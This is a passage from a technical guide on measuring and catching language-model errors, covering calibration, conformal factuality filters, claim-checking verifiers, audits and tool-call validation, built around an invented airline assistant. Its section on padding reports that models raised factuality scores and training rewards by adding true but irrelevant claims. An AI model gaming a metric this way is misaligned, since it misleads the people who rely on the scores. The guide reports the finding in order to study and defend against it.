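| Assistant | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
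|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 70% | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 99% | 95% | No | Yes | 0.27 |

Flat's confidence is perfectly accurate but useless for deciding which questions to decline. Inflated assigns 95% confidence to answers that are always wrong, yet a 97% cutoff would remove every error. With the airline's 72% threshold from the earlier example, all 30 of Inflated's wrong answers would pass the check.

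A developer with enough graded answers can correct Inflated's scores by treating 95% as 0% and 99% as 100%. Converting the scores can't help Flat, because it gives every answer the same score. Poor discrimination is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration in a signal used to decide when to decline.

The Brier score in the last column is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and Flat's is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model gets the best expected score by reporting its real chance of being right. But the score mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy, and here Flat scores better even though Inflated would be more useful with a suitable cutoff.

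Expected calibration error measures only calibration. It groups answers into bands by stated confidence and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. With ten equal bands, Flat scores 0 and Inflated scores 0.28. The result depends partly on how many bands the researcher chooses.

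### Stated confidence in current models

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

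Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, so raising the effort from low to standard helped, but raising it further made little difference.

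The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reportedly wasn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because its Brier score matched Claude's to three decimal places. The gap between Flash-Lite and the leaders is much more convincing.

Reasoning models also did well in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five of them, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model that always overstates its confidence by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1. The models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations.

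Models without reasoning also rounded their confidence to a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. If nearly all of a model's answers come with 90%, 95% or 100% confidence, an operator has only a few useful cutoffs to choose from.

Among other tests of newer models, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) scored 102 answers per model to questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time. Gemini had tied for the best score on *ConfidenceBench*, so reliable stated confidence on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another.

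Sánchez also gave six models tools to search a folder of invented financial documents and ran each of 41 questions three times. He reports that on this task the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This is a failure of discrimination, so no confidence cutoff would separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Whether a model had used up its search budget was a better signal. With irrelevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87.8% of the time when it answered freely, but only 44.0% of the time when it used up its budget and had to answer. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 87.0% and 71.6%. A system can record whether the budget ran out without access to the model's internals. The other four models almost never used up their budgets, though, so the signal wouldn't help with them. The test is also small, and its only author works for a company.

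One way to improve a model's stated confidence is reinforcement learning that rewards confidence matching the model's results. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this works poorly when a model starts out giving nearly the same high number every time, because it rarely tries the lower numbers that training could reward. In the paper's experiments, training models on confidence targets derived from their own sampled attempts before applying reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

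*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly reports that training made a model express uncertainty when it was wrong, instead of confidence, without degrading its reasoning. Analysis of the model's internals suggests that they already contained information about whether its answers were likely to be wrong, and that training mainly improved how the model converted this information into a stated number. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that activations reveal some errors that stated confidence misses.

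### Choosing how many questions to answer

To use any of these signals, an operator needs a cutoff. Operators usually take questions with known answers, rank the system's answers from most to least confident, and calculate the error rate among the top 40%, the top 60% and so on. Plotting these error rates against coverage, the share of questions answered, gives an error–coverage curve. The error rate falls as the system answers fewer questions if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones; otherwise the curve is flat.

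The figures below are for an invented airline assistant tested on 1,000 questions. The last column shows its score, with one point for each right answer and a deduction of 2.6 for each wrong one, the penalty used in the earlier example.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 200 | 20% | 280 |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% | 512 |
| 60% | 570 | 30 | 5% | 492 |
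| 40% | 388 | 12 | 3% | 357 |

Of these four options, the airline should choose 80%. Going from 100% to 80% removes 200 answers, of which only 80 (40%) are right, below the airline's threshold of 72%. Going from 80% to 60% removes another 200, but 150 of those (75%) are right, so they are worth keeping. If the airline had promised an error rate of at most 5%, it would have to choose 60% instead and pay human agents to handle the other questions.

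The operator reads the error rate from the graded answers and uses the confidence signal only to rank them, so the signal doesn't need to be calibrated. However, the method needs enough graded answers to estimate the error rate reliably. The 3% in the last row is based on just 12 mistakes, so another test could easily give 2% or 4%.

The best signal can also depend on coverage, the share of claims the system keeps. For GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system kept more than 80% of the claims, but P(True) did slightly better once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20%. An operator should therefore compare signals at the coverage the system will actually use, not just by their AUROC.

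### Conformal methods

An operator who reads a 10% error rate from a curve has an estimate. Conformal methods choose the cutoff by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to long answers. Instead of declining a whole question, their system removes the least certain claims. With 99 calibration cases and a target of at most 10% of answers containing a false claim, it works like this:

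1. Collect 99 questions like those the system will face, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into atomic claims and give each claim a confidence score.
3. Have people mark every claim true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims.
5. Sort the 99 cutoffs from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold.
6. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores below the threshold and join the rest into a shorter answer.

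Here is step 4 for one invented answer about an airline's bereavement fare.

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The fare covers the death of a parent. | 0.95 | Yes |
| Customers cannot claim it after travelling. | 0.80 | Yes |
| Customers must book by telephone. | 0.60 | No |
| The fare applies to international flights. | 0.40 | Yes |

The cutoff for this answer has to be just above 0.60. It removes the false claim about telephone bookings but also the true one about international flights. If the 90th smallest of the 99 cutoffs is 0.70, the system will remove from each new answer any claim that scores below 0.70.

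The 90 comes from (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error target. Here that is 100 × 0.9. A new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, but it is unknown because nobody has checked the answer's claims. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its cutoff is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. So there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is no higher than the threshold, in which case the threshold removes all the false claims. With 99 cases, the method can't handle an error target below 1%.

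The guarantee is that, for a random set of calibration cases and a random new question, the filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. The people who labeled the calibration claims decided what counted as false. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, accepted subjective ones and rejected any they couldn't verify.

The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence of calibration cases without changing the probabilities. The guarantee needs no other assumption about the model, and it holds even if the confidence scores are poor.

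The 90% guarantee applies to answers overall, so the rate can be lower on some subjects. If nine-tenths of customers ask about baggage and the rest about bereavement fares, the filtered answers could be free of false claims 93% of the time on baggage and only 60% on bereavement, and still average about 90%. Results also vary with the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 graded answers into halves, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of fully correct answers averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

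An answer with every claim removed counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure a useful answer either. In one math problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. It got the middle term wrong, and the system removed that step. The filtered answer contained no false steps but didn't reach the solution.

### How much text the guarantee removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many supported it. On biographies, removing about half of all claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, to as high as 93%. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10%.

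How much true content the system loses depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. If false claims get the lowest scores, the system can remove them first and keep nearly everything true, but if the scores are random, it has to delete most of the answer to meet the same target. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods that return a set of possible answers, where better scores produce smaller sets without changing the guarantee.

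*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on answers written from reference text with enough information to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter still left many answers empty. The researchers argue that developers should report the share of answers that are not empty, and whether those answers still contain enough to answer the question.

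In the same study, asking a model to score claims with a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging five scores consistently improved results. Having the model reason step by step before scoring didn't reliably help, and neither did using a larger model. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one, so a developer who wants to keep more text may gain little by paying for a larger scoring model.

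### When the subject or the system changes

All of these signals can become less reliable when the questions change, some more than others. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, the classifier on activations performed worse when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, so it did not need retraining. Activations were the best signal for persistent errors in Kim and colleagues' tests, but a developer who trains a classifier on them needs graded answers from the subject the system will handle.

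*Beyond Surface Statistics* argues that signals based on a model's final output can also weaken in a new subject, and proposes measuring how the question changes the model's uncertainty at each layer. If that signal keeps right answers ranked above wrong ones in the new subject, it should allow smaller answer sets. Measuring the signal requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who receives only text can't use it.

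A change of subject between calibration and use breaks the assumption behind a conformal method's guarantee. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that keeps the opening steps of a model's reasoning and aims to limit how often they contain an error to 5%. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic problems and tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. When it was calibrated on GSM8K and tested on the arithmetic problems, the rate was 5.1%. The second result was close to the target, but nothing guaranteed it, and an operator couldn't have known beforehand which result to expect.

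A filter can also miss its target when the answers differ from those used to calibrate it. Chen and colleagues calibrated their filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from smaller open-weight models. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration cases brought it back to the target, but the filter then left far more answers empty because the scores didn't separate these false claims from true ones.

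A developer can invalidate the guarantee by changing how the model runs, even if customers keep asking the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows mathematically that if a new configuration changes the distribution of scores, calibration and test scores are generally no longer exchangeable. An airline that switches to a newer model or changes its settings should therefore grade a new set of answers before relying on its old threshold.

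It should do the same when customers start asking about something new. If it can tell which subject a question belongs to, it can also set a separate threshold for each subject, so that good results on baggage don't hide poor ones on bereavement fares. With 99 cases per subject, people would have to check the claims in 990 answers to cover ten subjects.

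## Claim checking: testing an answer one statement at a time

Catching an error that a model repeats every time requires outside evidence. For a long answer, this means checking each statement separately against that evidence, because even a single sentence can be only partly right. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote for *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

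### From a draft to verdicts

Suppose a customer who bought her ticket in June asks how long she has to claim a bereavement fare. The airline's assistant drafts this: "For tickets issued before 1 March, customers had 90 days after travelling to claim. That limit no longer applies. You must apply before you fly."

A claim checker starts by splitting the draft into atomic claims. This is easy to get wrong because a sentence's meaning can depend on the sentences around it. Read alone, "That limit no longer applies" seems to mean that customers can claim whenever they like. A verifier would probably reject it, since the airline does set a limit, and the system would delete a correct sentence. To prevent this, the system restores the missing context before it looks for evidence.

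| Claim as split | Claim with its context restored |
|---|---|
| Customers had 90 days to claim. | For tickets issued before 1 March, customers had 90 days after travelling to claim the bereavement fare. |
| That limit no longer applies. | The 90-day allowance does not cover tickets issued on or after 1 March. |
| You must apply before you fly. | For tickets issued on or after 1 March, customers must apply for the bereavement fare before flying. |

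Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a small Llama model break answers into separate claims in five steps. It split each sentence, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing times, causes and comparisons, added background that the claim took for granted, and checked that the result was concrete enough to verify. The procedure produced about 11 claims per answer on 170 answers about misleading posts from Japanese social media. Human annotators classed 9% of those claims as opinions or other statements that nobody could verify. The model can also introduce errors when it restores missing details. If it added the wrong date, for example, the verifier would check a claim that wasn't in the draft.

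The system then looks for evidence on each claim. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) found that a new search for every claim worked better than reusing the passages retrieved for the question (*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*).

The verifier compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. If the assistant writes that the airport taxes are refundable, the claim is unverifiable if the fare page doesn't mention taxes, and refuted only if the page contradicts the claim. Verifiers often confuse these two verdicts. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles from memory, people and the automatic judge disagreed most over this distinction. The developers added a rule that changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's own explanation contains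 a phrase such as "does not mention".

The distinction matters most for obscure subjects. The project's follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), covers 20,092 claims. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims marked true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share marked false stayed under 2%. Claims that the evidence didn't settle made up almost all of the difference. A checker with only two verdicts would have had to call those claims true or false.

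Finally, the system acts on the verdicts. It can delete a claim, as conformal filters do with low-scoring ones, but the remaining text may no longer answer the question. Without its last two sentences, the draft above would tell the customer only about tickets older than hers. The system can instead have the model rewrite the claim from the evidence and check the new version, since the rewrite may contain a new error. Or it can send the claim to a person, which costs much more. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators check each one from scratch.

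### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues made this procedure a standard way to score long answers. If an answer has T atomic claims and a chosen source supports S of them, its score is S/T. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the questions it answers.

Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a model's list of the claims in each biography, and others checked the claims against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. All three did worse on people who rarely appear in training text, and worse towards the end of a biography.

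To avoid paying people to check claims, the researchers built an automatic version in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a model judges the claims. It estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%. But an average score can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because the mistakes partly cancel out. An accurate average is enough for ranking models, but a live system acts on each verdict, so every wrong one matters.

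SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google so that it could check answers on any subject. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a search query for a claim, reads the results and writes another query, for five rounds, before it judges whether the results support the claim. SAFE reads only the short snippets in the search results, so it can reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote further down the page. (It is the older checker that agreed with human annotators less often than Fan and colleagues' own judge did.)

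The choice of source can change a score more than the choice of model does. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. A claim marked unsupported may therefore only be missing from the source used to check it.

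### Padding and omissions

FActScore assumes that every claim matters equally, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Weighting every claim equally makes the score easy to inflate. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

Suppose the airline's assistant makes four claims. Three are true, but the fourth gives the customer the wrong deadline, so the score is 3/4, or 75%. If the assistant adds 16 trivial true claims, such as "A fare is the price of a ticket," the score rises to 19/20, or 95%, even though the customer still has the wrong deadline.

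Researchers often add a measure of detail, which they call recall:

recall = min(1, S/K)

K is the number of supported claims they expect in a good answer. With K = 20, padding raises the assistant's recall from 15% to 95%. The harmonic mean of the two scores rises from 0.25 to 0.95, so the measure meant to reward detail increases the reward for padding.

Models can raise their factuality scores by adding true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual and scored the results with VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that doesn't check relevance. One method's training reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every model that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained such claims. Removing them lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to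 15 points for general requests. These drops are probably too large, because only 55% of the claims removed by the model that judged relevance were actually irrelevant.

An operator can reduce the problem by scoring important claims separately. In a study by Niwa and colleagues, annotators judged that only a quarter of claims directly answered the question. All six models tested as verifiers were less accurate on those claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, because supplementary claims were more than twice as common.

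An omission is harder to detect. Suppose the assistant tells a customer who has already flown, "The bereavement fare covers the death of a parent, and you can apply online." Both claims may be supported, but she also needs to know that she can't apply after travelling. The checker has nothing to reject because the draft contains no claim about timing. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure omissions and that a model can even score higher by writing less.

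To catch an omission, the system needs a list of what the answer should contain. For a bereavement question, that might be who qualifies, when to apply and which tickets the rule covers. AMEGA, a medical test that Vladika and colleagues used, lists 1,337 such criteria for 135 questions. An airline could write such a list for its most common questions but not for every question a customer might ask.

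### Choosing a verifier

Claim checking requires at least one verdict per claim, so it can take much more computation than writing the answer. Vladika and colleagues' full process of checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as the first draft.

One way to save money is to use a small verifier, a model trained only to estimate whether a passage supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares one of these, MiniCheck 7B, with 12 general models. It argues that small verifiers are necessary when developers use verdicts as a training reward, because running a large model on so many claims is impractical. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines a small verifier with a knowledge graph, a database of relations between biomedical concepts.

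Another approach uses more computation on each claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that breaks a claim into parts and turns each part into a question for more than one model. It reportedly matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of whether documents support claims. The developers froze the system before the test and ran every claim once, so they couldn't tune it to the answers.

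General models can also act as verifiers, but their accuracy depends on how much evidence they have to read. Niwa and colleagues tested two commercial models and four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on the same 1,738 claims, varying the amount of evidence. The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the supported, refuted and unverifiable verdicts. Random guessing scores 0.313.

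| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

The small models did almost as well as the commercial ones when given the passage that settled the claim, but most fell behind when they had to choose among pages. A developer with a good search engine can therefore use a cheaper verifier.

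Showing the verifier the whole answer can make it less accurate. When the researchers added the question and the full response to the deciding passage, the share of claims one open model marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. This happened even though the model was instructed to use the surrounding text only to work out what words referred to. All four open models got much worse, apparently because they used the rest of the answer as evidence. The commercial models' results changed much less. For a small verifier, it is probably safer to write the context into the claim, as in the table of airline claims, than to supply the whole answer.

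### A model rereading its own work

The simplest check is to show a model its own answer and ask it to find mistakes. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* includes two prompts a patient could use, one for judging whether a statement is true and one for finding contradictions. A model can catch a contradiction by rereading because both statements are in the answer, but it is less likely to catch an outdated rule because it would be checking the rule against the same memory that produced it.

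The first row of the table above shows how well models judge claims from memory alone. GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 without evidence and 0.700 with extracts from up to ten pages. The claims came from other models' answers, so the test isn't strictly self-checking. A model may find its own errors harder to recognise.

Vladika and colleagues compared their claim checker with self-refine, in which a model criticises and then revises its own answer. The numbers below are points gained on AMEGA over the first draft.

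| Model | First draft | Gain from claim checking | Gain from self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Claim checking was clearly better for the smallest model, which had the least knowledge to draw on when rereading its answer. The difference was not significant for the Gemini models. Self-refine was better for GPT-4o, perhaps because AMEGA gives credit for covering each required point, and a model revising its whole answer can add missing ones. GPT-4o also did the grading and may have preferred its own revisions. So the comparison shows that rereading can improve an answer in ways other than catching false claims, but not that it catches them better than checking against evidence does.

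### When most flags are wrong

Rare errors lower a verifier's precision for single claims just as they do for whole responses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the verifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 40 false claims and flags about 48 of the 950 true ones. Only 40 of its 88 flags are right, or about 45%. In general,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

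where b is the share of claims that are false, r is the share of those that the verifier catches and f is its false-alarm rate.

The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% for 90% of the flags to be correct. Padding makes the problem worse. At a 5% rate, the 16 trivial truths in the earlier example would produce an average of 0.8 false alarms per answer.

Adding a second verifier and acting only when both object to a statement should reduce false alarms. If the second verifier had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, 32 correct flags and about 2 false alarms would remain, a precision of about 93%. The share of errors caught would fall from 80% to 64%. However, real verifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes.

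### Checking 606 flags by hand

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a claim checker on medical answers and then examined every claim it had flagged at the first check. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines dated 2021 to 2025. One hundred questions described patients, based on 89 published cases, and the other 60 asked for specific facts. A practising internist reviewed all the questions.

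GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, without hedging. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into claims, and a program retrieved five guideline passages for each claim. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines, running all 160 questions three times with each, for a total of 1,920 runs.

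The verifier flagged 606 claims at the first check. This is what the audit found.

| What was wrong | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The verifier had misjudged a claim consistent with the guideline | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

If only the 284 count as hallucinations, 47% of the flags were correct, with a range of 44.7% to 50.6% across the four search methods. The best method split recommendation tables into single recommendations and searched only the relevant section of the relevant guideline. It relied on information about which section each question came from, which a deployed system might not have.

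Many flags were repeats because the four search methods checked the same first drafts. The 284 correct flags came from 59 distinct errors on 39 questions. Two-thirds of these errors were wrong numbers or changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as writing "is recommended" for "should be considered". Only six were invented attributions to a part of the guideline.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims, using the same passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had misjudged. If the system had acted only when both models objected, 234 of 383 flags (61%) would have been right. That is better than the first verifier's 47%, but far below what it would be if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

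In a single run, the verifier flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors. Over three runs combined, it flagged 71% to 80%. The researchers recommend running the system three times where missing an error matters. Each run costs only about 1.7 cents.

Both figures should be read with caution. The 59 errors are those that at least one run flagged, so errors that every run missed don't count against the verifier. But the researchers describe one first draft per question in each run, which suggests that the three runs checked different drafts. A run may have failed to flag some errors only because its draft didn't contain them. A developer who checks one fixed answer three times may therefore gain less than these figures suggest.

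### Harm from correction

Depending on the search method, 85% to 95% of runs ended with no refuted claims. A claim can stop being refuted because the model corrected it, because the model made it vaguer, or because the verifier missed the problem the next time.

The system fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors and narrowed another 8 to claims that were easier to defend. But the verifier also objected to 75 distinct claims that were already right, and 15 of those ended up wrong. The rewriting model is told to fix the claims the verifier objects to, so a false objection may lead it to change a correct number.

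At the end of the runs, the verifier was still flagging 76 claims. Of these, 27 had been correct all along and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the errors (35%), and another 26 were original errors that the system had failed to fix.

The 17 may not account for all the damage. The audit judged that 44 of the first-check flags led to harmful corrections, so some errors introduced by rewriting apparently passed the verifier. An operator could avoid much of this harm by having a stronger model confirm each objection before anything is rewritten, since GPT-5.4 wouldn't have flagged the original claim in 45.5% of the 44 cases.

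### What the 1.7% leaves out

Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors reached only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%), and that the system reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude". The second figure compares 284 wrong claims with 32 answers. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell by a factor of about six.

More importantly, the 49 are only the errors that the verifier was still flagging. To estimate how many errors it had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had marked as supported at the first check. The internist did not see any model's verdict and found five of the claims wrong. The sample included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of the 14,274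 claims that the system accepted.

The paper doesn't convert this into a rate per answer, but the arithmetic is simple. Dividing 14,274 claims by 1,920 answers gives 7.4 accepted claims per answer, and dividing 452 errors by 1,920 gives 0.24, or about one undetected error for every four answers. If the errors are spread independently, the share of answers with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 = 21%

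which is about twelve times the reported 1.7%. The confidence interval gives a range of 5% to 40%. If errors tend to occur together in the same answers, the share is lower.

The estimate comes from first drafts, some of which changed in rewriting. But the 606 flags affected at most 606 answers, so at least 68% of the first drafts went out unchanged.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of the overall benefit. There were 736 errors at the start, of which the verifier caught 284 (39%) and missed 452. At the end, 452 + 49 = 501 remained, a reduction of about a third. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 19% to 62%, because the 3.2% is uncertain. This is a useful improvement for a few cents, but far less than a tenfold one.

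None of the five errors in the internist's sample involved invented information. In two of them, an answer defined an episode of fast heart rhythm as starting at 175 beats per minute when the guideline says 170. Masimov and colleagues think a checker that compared numbers and recommendation wording with the guideline would have caught four of the five. The accepted claims that GPT-5.4 flagged were wrong more often (3 of 11) than the other accepted claims (2 of 89), so its flags were also a good guide to which claims needed review.

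One clinician made all the study's expert judgements, and the models that wrote, checked and re-judged the answers all came from OpenAI. The study's exact rates may not apply to other subjects or verifiers.

### Cancer questions and other audits

Vladika and colleagues' system instead gives the model guideline passages before the model writes its first draft. GPT-4o then splits the answer into claims, judges each as true or false, and rewrites the false ones for up to three rounds. Medical raters assessed the verdicts and the final answers on four sets of questions.

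| Questions | Flags that were right | Errors caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

These flags were right more often than those in the cardiology study. GPT-4o is a larger model than GPT-4.1-mini, and drafts written from guidelines may contain clearer errors. Either could explain the difference, but the systems differed in too many ways to be sure. On the three sets that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the checker still missed about half of the errors.

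Half of the tumour-board answers improved, a far larger share than in the other question sets. The model could take most answers in those sets directly from a guideline, which left less to correct. One medically trained scientist rated the tumour-board answers under supervision, while four physicians rated the answers to the 60 cancer questions without knowing one another's ratings.

The paper's abstract also reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. The main GPT-4o system detected 25% to 50% of hallucinations on the three cancer sets.

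Developers can catch more errors if they accept more false alarms. Adding four worked examples to the prompts raised the share of errors caught from 44% to 78% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues accepted this because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms. With GPT-4o it usually did, though on the tumour-board cases it turned 17% of the wrongly flagged claims into false ones. MedGemma caught more errors than GPT-4o on the tuning questions, but rewriting turned 44% of the claims it wrongly flagged into false ones.

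Amatya and colleagues' audit suggests that flags can be unreliable even when errors are common. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The claims came from small models, and most of those in the biographies were unsupported, so a low error rate can't explain the false alarms. A more likely cause is that VeriScore rejects any claim its search finds no support for. A system that deleted every rejected claim would lose many true ones.

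The human labels in all these audits are also imperfect. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed mainly about how strict to be, such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checking claims from long research reports felt confident but were right about only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. They did better when they could examine a verifier's verdict and its reasons, and better still with a stronger verifier. A system that sends a disputed claim to a person should therefore include the evidence and the verifier's explanation.

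## Tool validation: checking calls, arguments and results by program

When a model uses tools, ordinary software can catch many of its errors without relying on another model's judgement. For example, a program can look up whether a booking exists, whereas experts may disagree about whether a source justifies the words "most states".

### Six checks on one refund

A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its fields. The model writes its calls as text, usually in JSON, a standard notation for labelled fields. Separate software carries out the calls, so it can inspect every request, such as a payment, before executing it.

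A program needs to check each tool call before it runs, because a wrong call can do harm before anyone has read it. An invented booking number in an answer wastes a customer's time, but in a tool call it can refund a stranger or cancel someone's seat.

Suppose a customer is owed $42.50 in airport taxes, and the airline's assistant writes this call:

```json
{"tool": "start_refund", "booking": "QX7R2M", "amount": 42.50, "currency": "CAD"}
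```

The software can run four checks before the refund and two after it.

| Check | What the program compares | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | The tool's name with the list of installed tools | The model calls "refund_taxes", which nobody has built |
| The arguments fit the schema | Each field with its required type and format | The amount is "about forty dollars" |
| The values match real records | The booking and amount with the reservations database | The airline has no booking QX7R2M |
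| The action is permitted | The logged-in customer and the sum with the refund rules | The booking belongs to another passenger |
| The call succeeded | The payment system's reply with the list of success codes | The payment system rejected the request |
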